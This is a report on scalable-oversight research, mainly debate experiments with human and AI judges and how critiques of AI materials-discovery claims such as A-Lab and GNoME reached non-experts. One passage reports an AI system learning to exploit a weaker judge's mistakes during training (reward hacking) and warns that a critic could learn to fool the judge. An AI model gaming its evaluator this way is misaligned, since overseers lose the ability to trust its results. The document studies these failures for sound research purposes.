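Searching the web also made people more confident in the AI system's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group paid a $15 bonus for almost every right answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have looked up individual claims in the system's explanation, found that some were true, and counted this in favour of its conclusion. A journalist writing about A-Lab could have made the same mistake by confirming that the robots were real, the laboratory was well known and the recipes were available.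 None of these facts bears on whether a powder contained a new compound.

### Quotations the judge can check

A debater can inform a judge only if the judge has some reason to believe the debater. Experiments that hide a text from the judge therefore often let debaters quote from it and use software to confirm that the quoted words appear there, so the judge knows that the quotations aren't made up.

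Verifying quotes changes what a dishonest debater can do. Suppose the question is whether a character in a story stole a ring. Without verification, one debater can say the story describes the theft, the other can deny it, and the judge can't tell who is right. With verification, a debater who wants to accuse an innocent character has to find a real sentence that looks suspicious, such as one where the character hides something in a drawer. The opponent can then quote the next sentence, which reveals that the hidden object is a letter. The debaters are now arguing about what the story means rather than what it says, and the judge is better able to decide that.

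Hiding the passage from the judge may also explain part of debate's early success. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from having two debaters search for evidence rather than from better reasoning by the judge.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested quotations separately from argument. Their participants judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and people working alone were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

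The researchers then used these difficult sentences to compare ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. They included a warning that quotations were guaranteed to come from the web page, but that the page could still be unreliable or irrelevant.

People working alone scored 69.3%. Those who saw search results and exact quotations, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%, the only significant improvement among the versions tested. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong.

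Also showing people the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy more when the fact-checker was right, to as much as 86%. But when the fact-checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided judges, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

One group saw a short debate, in which two complete outputs, including quotations, argued for opposite verdicts. The debate didn't help judges when the fact-checker's own verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong, and they did significantly worse with it than with quotations alone. Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored it. The experiment tested only a one-turn format, so it provides little evidence about longer debates. But it does show that adding an opposing argument to good evidence can remove the benefit of that evidence.

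In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quotations no longer helped. Showing people the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone.

Some evidence in chemistry is like a verified quotation, in that non-experts can check it. When Juelsholt cited a report of TaCrO4 from the early 1970s against MatterGen, anyone could look up the paper and confirm that it described that compound. Anyone can also check a published diffraction plot for a missing peak. As with quotations, confirming that the evidence is there does not tell an outsider how much it matters.

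### Judges that check and judges that summarise

With AI judges, researchers can run far more trials and read what the judge wrote before reaching its verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI system proposed and defended a solution. In the debate condition, a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. The judge could see the whole problem, so the experiment tested how well it could check an answer rather than find hidden evidence.

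The experimenters scored the judges on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. In three pairings, the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy. In the other two, it made no difference. Where debate helped, the improvement came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, without rejecting many more correct ones.

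In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge checked the solution much less often and summarised the disagreement instead. Because both conditions failed together, and in only two pairings, the experiment cannot show which matters more.

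A journalist who reports that critics dispute a discovery, without looking at the plot they criticize, is behaving like the unsuccessful judges. In the experiment, a single critique was also almost as useful as a critique followed by rebuttals. If the same is true of people, the later exchanges in a scientific dispute may help outsiders less than the original objection.

Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Many of these judges already knew the answers from their training, so a debate could hurt their accuracy more than help it.

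The researchers also formed panels of AI judges and instructed some members to begin with a false belief about the topic. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models with different assigned personalities, the figures were 11.1% for correct answers and 27.8% for wrong ones. Mixing therefore seems to favor correct answers, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of different models from that of different personalities. A journal that picks referees from several fields also gets a mixed panel, but the referees usually don't discuss the paper with each other.

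*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system practised mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge rewarded the solutions it judged correct. Without an opponent, the system quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance suffered. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate throughout training. The researchers warn that the critic can also learn to fool the judge unless training restricts what the critic can do. A-Lab's refinement software had a similar weakness, because its developers rewarded it for a small misfit and it had no opponent to propose a different compound.

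### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on the experimenters knowing the right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with solutions by specialists in each area. At first the best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have got several wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched every corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

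Other answer keys written by experts have been much worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Of the 202 questions without images, the audit singled out 98 on which the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not matched the key. It attributed 86 of these mismatches to faulty questions or keys, four to grading mistakes and eight to the model. Without the faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47% to 79%. The audit also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in a set on condensed-matter theory, the physics of solids and liquids.

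An audit that starts from questions where a model and the answer key disagree will miss any question that both get wrong in the same way, so the true number of errors could be even higher.

In a debate experiment with two possible answers, random errors in the key make a good method look less useful than it is. If a share e of the key is wrong and judges are truly right with probability a, the measured accuracy is

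a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and any difference between two methods shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. With 10% of the key wrong, a true advantage of 10 points appears as 8. Errors that reflect a common misconception are more harmful, because the key then penalises judges whom an honest debater has talked out of it.

The experiments with human judges differed in how they checked their answer keys. Recchia and colleagues had specialists check their answers, and Rahman and colleagues used claims that experts had compared with the scientific literature. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements and did not have specialists verify them. A-Lab's team also relied on a kind of answer key when it used database entries to select new compounds, and those entries wrongly marked many known disordered compounds as theoretical.

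Some recent work on sandwiching does not use a list of right answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people with little software development experience guide an AI system as it writes the requirements for a program. The measure of success is how close they come to what the system achieves under expert supervision. This is more like refereeing a paper, which also has no single correct verdict, but it works only if the experts agree on what a good result is.

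People can disagree about what a question means as well as about its answer. After their tests, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their physics problems didn't specify a convention, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the answer key to accept the conventions the AI systems had used. An experimenter who did the same for the word "new" would have to mark both the A-Lab paper and its critics as right.

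## When the critiques convinced non-experts and when they did not

We can see what outsiders made of the materials disputes from whether editors acted, how journalists worded their stories, and whether later articles repeated the original claims or qualified them.

The A-Lab dispute is the best documented. Journalists who wrote about the critique took it seriously, and Nature's editors eventually published a correction. But some scientists in neighbouring fields kept repeating the claim of 41 new compounds as if nobody had questioned it.

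### What editors did

PRX Energy received the critique by Leeman and colleagues on 30 January 2024 and published it 37 days later. Nature published the correction by Szymanski and colleagues 782 days after the original article. Its editors were slower because they had to wait for the team's re-analysis and then have it reviewed. In the correction, Nature thanks the correspondents who raised the problems, so their letters did reach people who could act on them.

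The editors could send the new analysis to specialists, so they did not have to decide for themselves who was right about the diffraction patterns. The correction therefore shows that they thought the objections were worth testing, but it is weaker evidence that the critics' arguments persuaded them.

The correction changed the abstract's wording as well as its numbers. The original abstract presented A-Lab's success rate as evidence that AI-driven platforms work for "autonomous materials discovery". In the corrected abstract, Szymanski and colleagues replaced "discovery" with "synthesis", which concedes the main point about novelty. They still describe the reduced success rate as "high".

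The American Physical Society, which publishes PRX Energy, promoted the critique in milder terms than the critics had used. Leeman and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "no new materials have been discovered" in the A-Lab work. APS wrote in its notice that the article "highlights current limitations" in identifying new materials autonomously. Someone who read only the notice would not have learned that the critics rejected an entire set of results.

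### What journalists wrote

Early coverage of GNoME drew on DeepMind's announcement. 404 Media later quoted some of its phrases, including the claim that many of the discoveries had "escaped previous human chemical intuition", which a reporter on a deadline could not easily test.

After Cheetham and Seshadri published their critique, some outlets adopted its conclusions. The Stack's headline, *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading*, combines the critics' phrase "scant evidence" with a blunter verdict. The two chemists had written only that they "would respectfully suggest" DeepMind had reported no new materials. By October 2025, Nature's own news feature was headlined "AI is dreaming up millions of new materials. Are they any good?" Cole (2025), a Cambridge physicist who works on AI-driven discovery, called that title contentious in *Data-Driven Materials Science* but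 agreed that predictions of new materials had become a particular point of dispute.

Coverage of A-Lab changed after the correction. In early 2024 Chemistry World attributed the objections to named critics and included Ceder's defence. In 2026 Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reported as fact that Nature had corrected the paper after outsiders questioned the novelty and the data. The article calls A-Lab "a test case for the field's current limits". It names none of the critics and does not mention that the team still claims 36 compounds.

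*Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* went into more detail. Dairaghi, a doctoral student in applied physics, wrote it in 2024 for a Northwestern University magazine, which later updated it to include the correction. The article describes the team's explanation of "novelty" as "a semantic retort", which is close to the critics' view.

Dairaghi also reports that the re-analysis found "a 12 percent rate of misattribution". That figure matches the five compounds that dropped out of the original 41 (5/41 is 12%), but none of the five was a confirmed misidentification. The team removed one for another reason and called the other four inconclusive. So Dairaghi, who has scientific training, sided with the critics but misread what the team had conceded.

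These articles are not a fair sample of the press, because an editor who thought the objections were trivial would have had no reason to run a follow-up. Outlets that never returned to the story did not report the critiques at all.

### What stayed in circulation

Later review articles are a better test of whether the critique reached other scientists. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* credits A-Lab with 41 new compounds from 58 targets. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* gives the same number, calls the compounds novel, and includes the 71% success rate. *Expanding the Horizons of Machine Learning in Nanomaterials to Chiral Nanostructures* presents A-Lab as the highest-profile example of laboratory automation.

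None of the three reviews mentions the objections where it describes A-Lab. A review finished before January 2026 could not have given the corrected figures, but the objections had been public since the week the A-Lab article came out. Reviews of this kind summarise hundreds of papers, and their authors often work from the abstracts, so Palgrave's posts on X and an article in a different journal were easy to miss.

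Catalogues also keep the old claim, as PubMed Central's summary line does. The US Department of Energy's database lists the article by Szymanski and colleagues under its original title, which includes "novel materials". In June 2026 the University of Minnesota's record still had the old abstract, with its claim of "41 novel compounds". The lead author's UCLA Samueli profile, *Nathan Szymanski*, also uses the original title.

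Stale records are poor evidence that anyone still believes the article's claims, because most are automatic copies that nobody has looked at since 2023. But they can mislead people who find the article through one of these catalogues and see no sign that its claims have changed.

*Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the company Discovered Materials of how well AI models find new insulating materials for computer chips, still uses the word "discovered", but more carefully. It ranks the models by "Materials Discovered", but the column heading adds that these discoveries are computational, and a second column counts those with a plausible route to synthesis. GNoME's critics had asked for this distinction, though the company may have arrived at it independently. The top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged four computational discoveries per run but had only one candidate with a plausible route to synthesis,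 and the other six models had none.

### Whether rebuttals usually change anything

The A-Lab reviews fit a pattern that researchers have measured in other sciences. In 2011 Jeannette Banobi and colleagues studied seven prominent fisheries papers that had drawn published rebuttals. F1000's *Rebut this* (2011) reports that scientists had cited the seven papers 2,982 times and the 24 rebuttals 323 times. The original papers averaged 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals.

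Banobi's team also scored how far each citing article accepted the original claim, on a scale where five meant full support, three meant neutrality, and anything lower meant rejection. Authors who cited a rebuttal were only neutral on average. In 8% of the articles that cited a rebuttal, the authors seemed to think the rebuttal supported the paper it attacked.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On* (2011) points out that the study is small and that all seven papers had appeared in Nature or Science. The second point makes the study more relevant here, since Nature also published A-Lab, GNoME and MatterGen. But scientists who ignore a rebuttal are not making a mistake if the rebuttal is wrong.

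*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) reduced that problem by choosing cases in which the new evidence was far stronger than the old. It examined four well-known psychology effects that large groups of laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce. One was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The classic experiment had 67 participants and found a very large effect, about two standard deviations. The replication had 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect, although it used a different version of the task.

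The researchers read the passages in which later articles cited the original studies and classified each citation as favourable, equivocal, unfavourable or none of these. They left out the year of the replication, because articles already in press could not have taken the replication into account. Favourable citations fell slightly after the replications, and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Among those that mentioned it and still cited the original favourably, about half explained why.

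*The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, a larger study with similar results, examined 95 replications from a single psychology project and found little evidence that scientists changed how they cited the original work.

Citation counts can mislead, however, because people cite a paper for many reasons. A 2006 article in Science on ocean biodiversity became famous for projecting that all marine fisheries would collapse by 2048, and fisheries scientists published ten rebuttals. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, checked 664 articles that cited it and found that only 11% mentioned the projection, so we can't tell from the other 89% whether the researchers citing it believed the projection.

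For the same reason, the roughly 1,000 citations of DeepMind's GNoME paper are weak evidence of belief in a tenfold expansion of known materials, since many probably cite the paper for its method or data. The two reviews that repeat A-Lab's figure of 41 are clearer evidence of belief, because that figure is the disputed claim.

Citations also miss people who read a critique and say nothing. *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), the preprint of the A-Lab critique by Leeman and colleagues, went online on 8 January. By an early count, readers had downloaded it 4,617 times and it had three citations. Some of those readers may have decided not to cite A-Lab, and no citation study would detect that.

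Psychologists and fisheries scientists mostly had to find a rebuttal in a separate publication. Readers of the A-Lab paper now have a correction attached to the article, which should work better, at least for those who open Nature's version. The correction is too recent to tell from citations whether it does.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares five critiques on six factors that might have made them convincing. MatterGen appears twice because the referee's objection to the novelty test and Juelsholt's objection to TaCr2O6 had very different results.

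| | A-Lab | GNoME | Carbon-capture list | MatterGen's novelty test | MatterGen's TaCr2O6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider see a flaw? | Yes, missed peaks in some plots | Yes, in a few entries | No | No | Partly, an earlier report of a close relative |
| Did both sides agree on the disputed word? | No, on "novel" | No, on "materials" | Yes, on binding energy | Yes, once the authors revised their test | No, on "novel" |
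| What data did the critics have? | Published plots | The full list | The full dataset | The manuscript | The original measurements |
| Did the other side concede? | Yes, after two years | One former DeepMind researcher did, on disorder | Yes, on the energies | Yes, during review | Not by June 2026 |
| Who were the critics? | Seven solid-state chemists | Mainly two materials chemists | A computational chemist's group | A referee chosen by Nature | One chemist |
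| Was there distrust already? | Little | Some, after A-Lab | Some | Yes, the referee cited the A-Lab critique | Probably a good deal |
| What changed? | Nature corrected the article; the press reports the doubts | The press reports the doubts; DeepMind stands by its claims | The authors replaced the energies | The authors tightened the test | Microsoft still calls the material novel |

The row on distrust is the least certain because it is mostly a guess based on the order of events. The last row also mixes different kinds of judges. The people who changed their minds about the carbon-capture energies were specialists, and the MatterGen researchers needed the referee's approval to publish, so they may have complied without being convinced. Only the A-Lab and GNoME columns provide much evidence about outsiders.

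Almost any explanation can be made to fit five cases when there are six possible causes. The comparison can at most rule out a simple explanation, if the supposed cause was present in a case where the critique failed or absent in one where it succeeded.

How much a critique achieves seems to be determined by how much of the claim depends on the flaw, although a visible flaw helps the critique get attention. Palgrave's first posts were about fits that plainly missed the data, and they reached the press within weeks. The odd formula H2O11 was just as visible, but DeepMind could keep its headline claim. The carbon-capture critique showed nothing that an outsider could see, yet it led the authors to recalculate their results.

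Outsiders also didn't need the two sides to agree on a definition. A-Lab's team and its critics never settled what "novel" meant, but journalists sided with the critics anyway because they already had an ordinary meaning of the word in mind. The disagreement had more effect on the people making the claims, since it let A-Lab's team withdraw the word without admitting that they had been wrong and lets Microsoft keep using it for TaCr2O6.

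Access to data does not explain which critiques succeeded. A-Lab's critics had the worst access, since they had to trace curves from published plots, yet their critique became the best known. Juelsholt had Microsoft's own measurements and could rerun the refinement, but Microsoft did not change its description. In the carbon capture dispute, good data helped the two groups of specialists agree. A non-expert who cannot use the data benefits only indirectly, when it brings the experts closer together.

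The critics' reputations do little to explain which critiques convinced non-experts, because the people they criticised were equally well regarded. A journalist could not easily have chosen between Ceder and Palgrave by reputation. Cheetham and Seshadri were established in their field, but DeepMind conceded nothing. Referee 3, who is still anonymous to readers, changed the MatterGen paper more than any famous critic did, but a referee has influence over publication regardless of reputation.

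If distrust of AI publicity were enough to convince non-experts, Juelsholt's critique should have had the easiest reception, because that distrust was probably highest in 2026. Microsoft is not a neutral judge of its own material, so this is a weak test. A stronger objection is that distrust helps bad critiques as much as good ones. For example, Chemical & Engineering News repeated the charge that duplicates were "flooding" databases of measured crystals, which the curators of one such database could largely answer.

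Of the six, a concession has the best record of convincing non-experts. Before A-Lab's correction, reporters described a disagreement between two groups of experts. Afterwards, Scientific American could state the problem as a fact without judging any diffraction pattern.

GNoME is the main case against the explanation that concessions convinced non-experts. Outlets reported the doubts in 2024, well before Cubuk's concession about disorder, which did not lead DeepMind to withdraw anything. Concessions also can't convince readers who never see them, such as those who find only the old A-Lab abstracts in library catalogues. And a journalist who waits for one side to concede has not evaluated the arguments, and would never reach a conclusion if the authors were wrong but refused to concede.

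### Believing every critic

In all five cases the critics were at least partly right, so a reader who automatically sided with them would have had a perfect record without understanding the chemistry. We cannot use these disputes to tell such a reader from a good judge, because they cover only papers that critics had chosen to challenge.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose AI systems produce 200 claims, of which 60 are wrong and 140 are sound. In the first scenario, writing a critique takes a lot of work, so critics choose carefully and challenge 30 of the wrong claims and only five of the sound ones. In the second, writing a critique takes little work, and critics challenge 50 of the wrong claims and 100 of the sound ones.

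We can compare a reader who believes every critic with one who weighs the arguments well, accepting 90% of the correct critiques and rejecting 80% of the mistaken ones.

| Invented numbers | Critics choose carefully | Critics challenge most claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims challenged | 30 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Sound claims challenged | 5 of 140 | 100 of 140 |
| Verdicts right, reader who believes every critic | 30 of 35 (86%) | 50 of 150 (33%) |
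| Verdicts right, reader who weighs the arguments | 31 of 35 (89%) | 125 of 150 (83%) |

The two readers get almost the same score when critics choose carefully, and their scores differ only when many of the critiques are mistaken. Critics in the materials disputes seem to have chosen carefully so far, but mistaken critiques may soon become common, since an AI system can write a plausible objection to any paper in minutes and AI critics are known to report faults that do not exist.

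The scores also leave out the claims that nobody challenged. In the first scenario, there are 165 of these, and both readers believe them all, including 30 that are wrong, which is as many wrong claims as the critics catch. Nobody knows how many of the unchallenged claims about materials are wrong.

The little evidence about how outsiders handle the weaker arguments in a good critique is not encouraging. 404 Media made Cheetham and Seshadri's sample sound more random than it was, and the report about "flooding" repeated the critics' case at full strength. Both times, a non-expert accepted a critic's overstatement along with the sound part of the critique. But both examples came to light because someone noticed the mistake, so they are subject to the same selection effect.

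### A controlled test

An experiment could distinguish good judgement from automatic trust in critics, and most of the material for it is already public. The supplementary files of the corrected article by Szymanski and colleagues contain diffraction patterns of A-Lab's reported successes, refined both with and without human help, and the structures used.

The judges should be people like those who had to form an opinion in 2023, such as science journalists, journal editors and machine-learning researchers. None should be able to refine a diffraction pattern or have followed the A-Lab dispute. They would all first read the same page on how to read a refinement plot. The experimenters would hide the names of the laboratory and the critics so that the judges could not decide by reputation, and would block web searches because the correction would give away some of the answers.

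Each judge would then see a series of claims, each with its plot, under one of three conditions:

- the claim alone, with a neutral text about the compound that is as long as the critique the other groups read
- the claim and a critique
- the claim, the critique and a reply from someone defending the claim

The question has to be narrow enough for a crystallographer to test, such as "Could compounds already on record explain this pattern equally well?" Asking "Is this material new?" would restart the argument about definitions. Judges should also be allowed to answer that the data are inconclusive, as the team itself concluded for four of its compounds.

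The answer key is the hardest part. Three or more crystallographers who took no part in the dispute could analyse the original measurements separately, without seeing either side's conclusions, and the experiment would use only the patterns on which they agreed. That might leave too few sound claims, so the experimenters could add powders they had mixed themselves from known compounds, as Fei and colleagues did to test Dara, because the correct answers for those would be certain.

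Half of the claims should be flawed and half sound, and every claim should get a critique, so the critiques of the sound claims would be mistaken. A specialist would have to write these mistaken critiques and make them as persuasive as possible, for example by calling a small bump in the background a missed peak. The replies to correct critiques would likewise have to defend a wrong answer. Judges should know that some of the critiques are mistaken, but not how many.

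A simple score for each condition is

J = (share of flawed claims rejected) − (share of sound claims rejected)

A judge scores 0 either by believing every critic and rejecting every claim (1 − 1) or by ignoring every critic and rejecting none (0 − 0). A perfect judge scores 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that judges who see only the claim reject 30% of the flawed claims and 20% of the sound ones, for a J of 0.1. If critiques raised those shares to 80% and 70%, J would still be 0.1, because judges would reject more claims without getting better at telling flawed ones from sound ones. If a reply then lowered the second share to 30% and left the first at 80%, J would rise to 0.5, and the critique would have become useful only with the reply.

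With 60 judges in each condition and 12 claims per judge, the experiment could probably detect a difference in J of about 0.15 between two conditions. That estimate assumes the answers are independent. They would not be, because some judges are better than others and some plots are easier to read, so the experiment would need more judges. Even then, a few dozen compounds would be a narrow basis for conclusions about other kinds of evidence.

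A fourth group could read a reply in which the defender concedes part of the claim. The concession would be justified for half of the claims, but for the other half the defender would be giving up something true. If judges accepted the concession in both cases, they would be relying on it rather than on the evidence. The coverage of A-Lab's correction suggests this kind of reliance but cannot prove it.
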